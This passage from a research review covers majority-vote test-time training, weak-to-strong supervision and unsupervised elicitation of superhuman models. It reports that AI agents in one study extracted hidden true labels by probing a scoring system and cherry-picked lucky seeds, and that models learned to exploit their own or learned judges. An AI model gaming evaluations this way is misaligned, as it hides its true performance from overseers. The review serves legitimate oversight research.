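Wang and colleagues show that training on a small set is not always safe. They trained five models on AIME25, a set of 30 competition problems, and tested them on the same problems. This is called *test-time training* because the model adapts to the questions it has to answer. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct started with accuracies of 0.8 and 0.3 percent, and both collapsed under all four methods tried. In one of these runs, the share of responses that agreed with the majority rose toward 100 percent, but the majority answers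 were almost never correct and the model's accuracy fell to zero. On the same problems, ordinary majority voting raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 6.1 to 17.4 percent.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different problems. With 32 wrong votes, the model in He and colleagues' experiment also learned wrong answers to its training problems but improved on others. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy on the training problems. Those are the problems that matter in test-time training, so a model needs to favor the correct answer on enough of them from the start.

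One of the four methods, introduced in the same paper, makes more cautious updates when the vote is close. This addresses sampling errors but can't correct the model when its most likely answer is wrong. Across all models and benchmarks, the method matched or beat the best alternative in 24 of 30 comparisons, including the two on AIME25 in which every method collapsed.

### Why wrong votes can produce a good update

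Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that looking at one question at a time overstates the damage from wrong votes. A model trains on a batch of questions at once. Each question contributes a *gradient*, a direction in which to change the weights, and each update follows the sum of these gradients. With 64 or more questions per batch, a question's own gradient caused less than 1 percent of the change in the model's responses to it, and the other questions' gradients caused the rest.

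What matters is then how the errors add up. Let $G_{\text{true}}$ be a batch's update with true answers and $G_{\text{vote}}$ its update with majority answers. Wilson and colleagues split the latter into two parts,

$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1-b)\,G_{\text{true}} + E,$$

where $E$ is perpendicular to $G_{\text{true}}$. The number $b$ is the *shrinkage*, the share of the correct update that is missing. Shrinkage mostly slows learning down. The *misdirection*, $R = \lVert E \rVert / \lVert G_{\text{true}} \rVert$, measures how far the update points elsewhere. Without shrinkage, a misdirection of 0.25 turns the update by 14 degrees, and a misdirection of 1 turns it by 45 degrees.

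For a batch of $B$ questions, a share $\varepsilon$ of which have wrong majority answers,

$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1 + (\varepsilon B - 1)\,\rho_e}{1 + (B-1)\,\rho_g}.$$

Here $s_g$ is the typical length of one question's true-answer gradient, and $s_e$ is the typical length of one wrong vote's contribution to $E$. The *error coherence* $\rho_e$ is the average alignment between the errors on different questions. It is 0 if they point in unrelated directions and 1 if they are all the same. Similarly, $\rho_g$ is the average alignment between the true-answer gradients on different questions.

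Unrelated errors partly cancel. A hundred of them, each of length 1, add up to a total length of about 10, whereas a hundred identical ones add up to 100. True-answer gradients share a common direction, so in a large batch they outgrow unrelated errors however many votes are wrong. If the errors also share a direction, the misdirection approaches

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e}{s_g}\sqrt{\frac{\rho_e}{\rho_g}}$$

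and larger batches do not reduce it further.

The table gives the misdirection when 30 percent of the votes are wrong, $s_e = s_g$ and $\rho_g = 0.008$. The shared errors have a coherence of 0.045. Both alignment values are close to ones that Wilson and colleagues measured.

| Questions per batch | Unrelated errors | Errors with a shared direction |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| 256 | 0.31 | 0.66 |
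| 10,000 | 0.06 | 0.71 |

Unrelated errors and errors that share a direction do similar damage in small batches. In large batches, the damage from unrelated errors almost disappears, while errors that share a direction do slightly more damage than in small ones.

### Measuring the updates

To test the theory, Wilson and colleagues calculated the updates from majority answers and from true answers on the same responses. Even two updates from true answers differ if they come from different questions, so the researchers split the questions in half and compared updates across the two halves. The table shows the cosine of the angle between the updates, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The last column estimates what the cosine between the majority-answer and true-answer updates would be with unlimited questions.

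| Model | True vs. true | Majority vs. true | Majority vs. true, unlimited questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.84 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.61 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.01 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.37 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.44 | 0.40 | 1.01 |

Estimates can slightly exceed 1 because of sampling error. On all five models, majority answers gave an update in nearly the same direction as true answers. In Qwen3-4B-Base, the errors from wrong votes were about as unrelated to each other as the gradients from random rewards.

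The researchers then corrupted the true rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base in two ways. When they flipped about 30 percent at random, the estimated cosine stayed at about 1. The theory predicts that such flips shrink the update to 40 percent of its length without changing its expected direction. When they flipped the same share by a common rule, choosing the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones, the cosine fell to −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the correct direction. With 20 percent flipped, the cosine was 1.01 for random flips and 0.29 for rule-based ones. Burns and colleagues had found a similar contrast between random and patterned label errors in finetuning, and error coherence is a way to measure the difference.

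The main analysis excluded questions on which the model's responses were all right or all wrong, which left 164 of 256 for Qwen3-4B-Base. The all-wrong questions matter because a majority vote can reward some wrong responses over others, while true answers give them all the same reward and so contribute nothing to the update. Including the excluded questions raised the misdirection from 0.43 to 0.75, although the estimated cosine with unlimited questions stayed close to 1. Questions that the model never answers correctly are common in very hard tasks, so misdirection may be larger there.

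### From one update to a whole run

The two accounts are compatible. He et al. analyze the effect of repeated votes on a single question, where the leading answer always wins. Wilson et al. analyze one update on many questions, where correct votes on some questions can outweigh a wrong vote on another. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the update still favored correct responses on 82 percent of those questions.

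Some wrong majority answers also became correct on questions the model had not trained on. Of 66 difficult problems with a wrong majority answer at the start, 13 (20 percent) had a correct one after 20 steps of majority-vote training, compared with about 7 percent from sampling alone. The theorem by He and colleagues does not cover such cases, because it assumes that the majority answer stays the same.

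But updates can point in a good direction at each step and still not produce a good final result. After 20 steps, training on majority answers had raised the accuracy of single responses to a standard set of 500 problems by 24 percentage points, and training on true answers had raised it by 26. The accuracy of a vote among 64 responses rose from 74.7 to 77.2 percent with majority answers and to 84.5 percent with true ones. Majority-vote training mostly taught the model to give in one try the answer it would previously have reached by voting. In a test after 10 steps, doubling the batch size did not close the gap.

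Errors at different steps can also add up. Wilson and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.03 between the errors at different steps, compared with 0.40 for the true-answer updates and 0.001 for random rewards. At step 20, the error was 24 percent as large as the true-answer update. If these figures stayed constant over a long run, the accumulated error would shrink to about $0.24 \times \sqrt{0.03/0.40} \approx 7$ percent of the accumulated true-answer updates. This rough calculation suggests that training collapses only if the errors become more aligned across steps or the useful signal fades.

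The run in which every answer became 1 looks like an extreme case of rising coherence. Wrong votes on thousands of questions were all for the same answer and pushed the shared weights in one direction. The errors may have been mostly unrelated at first and become coherent once one answer gained a small lead across many questions. This is a hypothesis, because Wilson and colleagues trained for only 26 steps and did not measure coherence through a collapse.

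If the hypothesis is right, a supervisor should try to keep errors unrelated as well as rare. Varied questions should help, as should having the current model do the voting. In one test, majority answers from the original model were almost as accurate as those from the current one, but they produced only 63 percent of the update that true answers would give, compared with 98 percent for the current model's answers. The theory also suggests that a misconception widely shared among human supervisors would affect many questions in the same way, and that neither more votes nor larger batches would remove it.

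### Checking answers with tools

For some tasks, a computer can check an answer without knowing the correct one in advance. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) adds such a check to the vote. A language model translates the calculations in each response into a short program and runs it. If the result matches the response's final answer, the response gets more than one vote, usually five.

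Suppose 8 of 20 responses give the same wrong answer, 7 give the correct one, and the other 5 are scattered. Each response that passes the check counts as five votes. If one wrong response and three correct ones pass, the wrong answer gets $7 + 5 = 12$ votes and the correct one gets $4 + 15 = 19$. An imperfect check can therefore change the majority answer, but it has to come early. In the example that began at 40 percent, the wrong answer leads by almost six to one after four updates, so even a perfect check could not reverse the result with five votes per verified response.

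Liao and colleagues tested five models on three math problem sets, and checking improved on plain majority voting in all 15 comparisons. The largest relative gain was on AIME 2024, where a small math-focused model's accuracy rose from 15.8 to 20.8 percent. This set has only 30 problems, so the gain is one and a half problems on average.

The gain was much larger on logic puzzles about characters who either always lie or always tell the truth. Accuracy started at 52 percent, fell to 49 percent with plain majority voting and rose to 79 percent when a logic program checked the responses. On these puzzles, the program could reliably test exactly the property that mattered.

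In mathematics, the model that wrote the checking programs judged responses correctly only about 73 percent of the time. Accepting only verified responses discarded many correct ones, so it worked less well than giving verified responses extra votes. With a weaker checking model, the pseudo-labels became less stable than under plain majority voting.

A model can also be rewarded based on its own checks of its answers. In an experiment by He and colleagues, a model judged its own solutions to an arithmetic game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Solutions to this game are hard to find but easy to check. After around 200 steps, the rewards became less accurate as the model learned to exploit its own checking, but they later recovered, and the share of correct solutions kept rising. A version of the model that had not been trained to follow instructions succeeded with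 only one of the two prompts the researchers tried.

Using a separate model to judge responses is not enough to prevent collapse. Ye and colleagues tried replacing the vote with scores from three learned models that rate the quality of reasoning, and accuracy fell from about 53 percent to between 0 and 2 percent within 40 steps. A learned judge may have weaknesses that recur across questions, and training can exploit them.

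Running a program avoids some of these weaknesses, but it tests only what someone has turned into a program. If a response misreads the question and then calculates correctly, a program based on its reasoning may confirm the wrong answer. If many responses misread similar questions in the same way, the check would give extra votes to systematic errors. Developers could look for these errors by using a few trusted answers to questions on which the check and the majority agree. They would need to record which kinds of question the errors occur on as well as how many there are, because an error rate that is harmless when errors are random can be ruinous when they follow a pattern.

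## What experiments on today's models can show about superhuman ones

Researchers found the failures described so far by comparing models' answers with known ones. Many of the successes also depended on known answers, which researchers used to choose settings, layers or stopping points. In 2018, Oliver and colleagues measured a milder form of this problem in semi-supervised learning.

### Benchmarks that flattered the methods

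They suspected that earlier studies had compared carefully tuned semi-supervised methods with carelessly tuned baselines. To make the comparison fair, they rebuilt the methods on one type of network and gave each 1,000 trials of automatic tuning. They gave the same number of trials to a baseline trained only on the labeled images. The table gives error rates in percent.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | SVHN, 1,000 labels |
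|---|---|---|
| Labeled images only | 20.26 | 12.83 |
| Pseudo-labeling | 17.78 | 7.62 |
| Consistency between two random passes | 16.37 | 7.19 |
| Consistency with a running average of the network | 15.87 | 5.65 |
| Consistency under the most disruptive tiny change | 13.86 | 5.63 |
| The same, plus entropy minimization | 13.13 | 5.35 |

Unlabeled images still helped, but less than earlier studies had suggested. Laine and Aila had reported that training a network to make consistent predictions across random passes cut the CIFAR-10 error by 22 points, from 34.85 to 12.36 percent. Compared with the well-tuned baseline, the gain was 4 points. A larger network with stronger safeguards against overfitting reached 13.4 percent error without any unlabeled images.

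Oliver and colleagues also pretrained the standard network on ImageNet, a large labeled collection of photographs, and then finetuned it on the 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels. Its error was 12.09 percent, lower than that of any semi-supervised method on the same network. The error was still 12.91 percent when they removed the 252 ImageNet classes that resembled CIFAR-10 classes. Pretraining on ImageNet did not convincingly help with house numbers. Still, the CIFAR-10 result suggests that the gains from semi-supervised learning measured on randomly initialized networks may be smaller for a pretrained language model, which has already learned much of what unlabeled data would teach it.

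The methods also benefited from unlabeled images that matched the task. In one test, the network had to distinguish six kinds of animal, with 400 labeled images of each and unlabeled images from four classes. When too few of those four classes were among the six animals, training with the unlabeled images could produce a worse network than training without them. Oliver and colleagues did not retune the methods for this test, and retuning might have reduced the harm.

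Large validation sets were a third advantage. For $n$ validation examples, Oliver and colleagues use a bound on the chance that the measured error differs from the true error by $p$ or more:

$$\text{chance} \le 2e^{-2np^2}.$$

This bound covers the worst case and requires about 18,400 examples to measure an error rate to within 1 percentage point with 95 percent confidence. For an error rate near 6 percent, a standard approximation gives about 2,200 examples, still more than twice the 1,000 training labels for SVHN. When the researchers shrank the SVHN validation set to 100 examples, they could no longer tell which method was better, even when comparing them on the same examples.

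Some of this history has recurred in research on supervising stronger models. For instance, Shrivastava and colleagues reproduced much of ICM's benefit with simpler prompts that were not tested in the original study.

### Choosing a model without true labels

A supervisor with no trusted labels for the task lacks even a small validation set. Burns and colleagues measured how much this matters when deciding how long to train. On the language tasks, stopping when performance on the true labels was best gave a PGR about 15 percentage points higher than training to the end, and about 10 points higher than stopping when performance on held-out weak labels was best. Stopping by weak labels therefore gave only about a third of the possible benefit. On reward modeling, stopping by true labels gave a PGR about 5 points higher than training to the end. These figures may be slightly too high, because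 the best of many noisy measurements tends to be partly lucky.

Weak labels are a poor guide to a student model's accuracy because they reward it for copying the supervisor's errors. Suppose a supervisor answers 70 percent of yes/no questions correctly. Early in training, the student repeats 90 percent of the supervisor's correct answers and 40 percent of its wrong ones. Later, it repeats 95 percent of the correct answers and 70 percent of the wrong ones. The student's agreement with the supervisor has risen from 75 to 87.5 percent, but its accuracy has fallen from 81 to 75.5 percent.

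| Stage of training | Agreement with the supervisor | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 75% | 81% |
| Late | 87.5% | 75.5% |

A supervisor who decides when to stop training by how often the student agrees with them would choose a later, less accurate version of the student. This matters most when the student is much stronger than its supervisor. In those pairs, Burns and colleagues often saw accuracy rise and then fall before the student had gone through the training data once. When the gap in strength was small, accuracy usually kept rising.

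The same difficulty affects the choice between methods. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they checked results against true labels many times while developing their methods, although they held back their largest model and about half of the language tasks. Wen and colleagues let their AI agents check scores without limit. One agent trained students from many random seeds, kept the highest-scoring one and used it to train the next generation.

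Such selection can produce an apparent gain by chance alone. If 100 equally good students have scores that vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest score will on average be 2.5 points too high. If the gap between the supervisor and a student trained on true labels is 10 points, this adds 25 percentage points to the PGR.

Some agents even extracted true labels from the scoring system by changing their answer to a single question and checking whether the score went up or down. The researchers disqualified the hacks they detected and tested two of the methods on new tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the best method recovered 94 percent of the gap on mathematics and 47 percent on code. The second recovered 75 percent on mathematics but made results worse on code. The best method's success was therefore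 not only due to lucky selection, but a supervisor could not have known in advance which of the two would work on code.

### Human errors may be easier to copy

Even a perfectly fair weak-to-strong experiment differs from supervising a superhuman model. Burns and colleagues name two differences, both of which could make current results too optimistic.

A superhuman model may easily imitate its supervisor's errors, because pretraining on human writing teaches it to predict people. The students in current experiments had no comparable training in predicting small models. Human errors are probably easier to copy than a small model's errors, but harder to copy than labels stated in the question itself. The experiments do not show where human errors fall between these two cases.

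Experiments with human supervisors could reduce this uncertainty. Burns and colleagues suggest having third-grade children label data for a strong model and checking whether the results resemble those from small-model supervisors. Some studies have already trained models on faulty human judgments, but they didn't make this comparison. Canavan and colleagues cite one in which finetuning on people's mistakes made models worse than before, and another in which human feedback made models more convincing to people but no more accurate. Both results fit the concern that models learn what people accept as correct.

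### Superhuman knowledge may be harder to reach

The second difference is that simple science questions like those in the language tasks have probably appeared online with their answers, so the student may have read them in pretraining. The weak labels then only have to bring out something the model has seen people do. A superhuman model may instead have learned its most important skills through reinforcement learning, without seeing a person demonstrate them.

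Burns and colleagues expect this difference to favor prompting more than finetuning, because a prompt works best when it resembles text the model has seen. They did not test this, but if they are right, the difference also affects ICM and iterated few-shot labeling. Both methods put examples into prompts, and researchers tested them on benchmarks that had been public for years.

The experiment in which AlexNet supervised two DINO vision networks avoids this problem, because DINO had learned from images without class labels or text. After training on AlexNet's labels for 40,000 ImageNet photographs, the two networks recovered 57.8 and 41.5 percent of the gap. Weak labels can therefore bring out knowledge that no one expressed in the model's training data.

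The experiment still leaves a lot open:

- **The concepts were familiar to people.** DINO's own training images also came from ImageNet, whose creators had searched for pictures of each class. The choice of images may have made the classes easier to find, even without labels.
- **The students had little freedom.** Only a linear classifier on top of DINO learned from AlexNet's labels, while DINO itself stayed fixed. A student that can change its whole network may copy more errors.
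- **The stronger student had the lower PGR.** Two students with different architectures and training lengths cannot establish a trend, but a supervisor would want to know whether PGR keeps falling as students improve.
- **The supervisor was not human.** DINO had no special ability to predict AlexNet's mistakes, so the first difference remains.

Another approach is to use tasks on which models already outperform people. Wen and colleagues tested ICM on guessing an author's gender. They could score the answers because the true labels did not depend on anyone's ability to guess. But they did not train a student on human guesses, so the experiment does not show whether a capable model would copy human errors.

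Wen, the study's first author, argues in an online discussion that elicitation methods could scale to superhuman models, and that there are workarounds for getting objective answers to some superhuman tasks. Forecasting may be one such task, since forecasts can eventually be checked against what happens. These tasks would make much better tests than most current benchmarks, but researchers would have to choose ones whose answers people can eventually check. A method that predicts elections well might still misjudge whether a complicated plan is safe, and people wouldn't discover the error if they never found the plan's flaw.

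### Failures that nobody would notice

Canavan and colleagues call this danger *silent failure*. Their example is using unsupervised elicitation to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. If the method fails, its users may find out only after a catastrophe.

A supervisor without true labels can still measure several things about a student, but the student can do well on all of them and still have learned the wrong concept. Suppose a supervisor judges every easy question and 70 percent of the hard ones correctly, and never accepts both a statement and its negation. One student might learn to give the correct answer, while another learns to give the answer the supervisor would give.

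| Measurement | Correct student | Student that imitates the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the supervisor on hard questions | 70% | 100% |
| Opposite answers to a statement and its negation | 100% | 100% |
| Same answers after training with another random seed | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on easy questions with trusted labels | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on hard questions (the supervisor cannot measure this) | 100% | 70% |

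The imitator does at least as well as the correct student on everything the supervisor can measure. No combination of the first four measurements would favor the correct student unless the supervisor counted disagreement as a good sign, and a student can also disagree because it is wrong.

Agreement between several models is more useful if they make different mistakes. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, so getting the same answer from three strong models may be little better than getting it from one.

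Consistency tests can expose some bad students. If people contradict themselves on hard questions, a student that imitates them may too. But a student that passes may still not have learned the intended concept, since Farquhar and colleagues proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the consistency requirement of contrast-consistent search.

*Stability across seeds* shows that the result does not depend on chance. Splitting examples along the direction in which their activations vary most involves no random choices, so repeating it gives the same result. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, this method reliably found a character's opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

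*Easy trusted examples* help only if the right and wrong concepts give different answers on some of them. If "true" and "what people believe" give the same answer on 99.9 percent of easy questions, there is a 74 percent chance that 300 randomly chosen easy questions include none on which the two differ. The supervisor would do better to look for questions that people used to get wrong and can now answer with certainty.

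Burns and colleagues list other properties that one might check without true labels. For example, bringing out the right concept should not require large changes to the model. Checking this could help rule out a concept that the model barely represents, but it may not rule out human opinion, which a superhuman model will probably also represent very well.

Canavan and colleagues recommend testing methods on datasets that contain the main difficulties of the intended use. They are also cautious about their own tests, because a real task may involve a difficulty that nobody thought to include.

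### A homework exercise as a test case

A small public experiment shows how these signals can mislead. *Retrospective on my unsupervised elicitation challenge* (Filan, 2026) describes a fill-in-the-blank exercise from an Ancient Greek textbook that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 kept getting wrong. Filan could see the mistakes after studying the language for only a week. The challenge was to get a correct answer from the same model without knowing any Greek.

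The difficulty was in the accents, which change depending on the neighboring words. Opus 4.6 adjusted only some of them. It seemed able to apply the rules, since all the accents were correct when Filan translated the passage into English and had the model translate it back. It could also fix its mistakes after fairly specific hints, but a person had to know what to hint at.

Filan received a little over 20 submissions, and none that used Opus 4.6 was correct. Most participants asked the model to check its own work or to choose the best of many attempts. Filan's impression is that these approaches did worse on average than just giving the model the exercise. Opus 4.6 almost never identified accents as something to check, and for some words it never produced the correct form, so there was no correct attempt to choose.

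The comments on the original post, *My unsupervised elicitation challenge*, show how convincing a wrong answer could look. One reader got an answer from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and asked Claude, ChatGPT and a second Gemini account to check it rigorously. All three called it correct, but by the rules Filan later explained, the answer was missing an accent in one sentence. Another participant asked how to validate an answer before submitting it, and Filan replied that the point of the challenge was that you more or less couldn't.

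One objection is that the exercise was ambiguous, since it could reasonably be read as asking for the listed words to be inserted unchanged. Filan answers that other exercises in the book require changing the words, and that Opus 4.6 changed some accents. Even if the objection is partly right, the case is instructive, because the model may have performed a different task from the one intended. A single corrected accent could have revealed the misunderstanding, as seed labels classically do.

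Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 slightly over a week after the challenge began, and it solved the exercise on the first try when Filan let it reason before answering. Filan guesses that the new model was more capable in general and perhaps divided Greek text into more convenient pieces, but a commenter who compared the two models found almost no difference in how they divided the Greek.

### What each kind of study can establish

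If today's tests are easier than the real problem, a failure should be more informative than a success. Filan's case is an exception, because a more capable model may overcome a failure to apply what it knows. Greater capability is less likely to help when the labels and rules fit several concepts equally well. Researchers need to know the cause of a failure before they can predict whether it will persist in more capable models.

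Burns and colleagues recommend listing an experiment's assumptions and testing how much the results change when each one is varied. For instance, researchers could train the same student with a series of equally accurate supervisors whose errors are increasingly easy to predict. If PGR fell gradually, they could cautiously estimate what would happen with human errors. If it dropped sharply at some point, they would have to find out whether human errors are more or less predictable than the errors at that point.

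The table sets out what the different kinds of evidence can support.

| Kind of study | Can establish | Cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Theorems | What follows from stated assumptions, including when the available information cannot identify the target concept | That a real superhuman model and its supervisors meet the assumptions |
| Weak-to-strong experiments | Whether a method improves on plain finetuning for particular models, tasks and patterns of error | How much a superhuman model would copy human errors |
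| Experiments without labels | That a model can apply a concept it already has without labeled examples | That a method has found the right concept on a task nobody can score |
| Stress tests | That a method fails under a particular difficulty | That a method which passes will handle difficulties missing from the test |
| Studies of training dynamics | How errors spread during training, and which signs come before a collapse in the models studied | That a stable training run has produced correct answers |
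| Tasks on which models outperform people | Whether a method gets better answers than people do when true labels exist | That it is equally reliable when no true labels will ever exist |
| Single cases | That a type of failure can happen | How often it happens |
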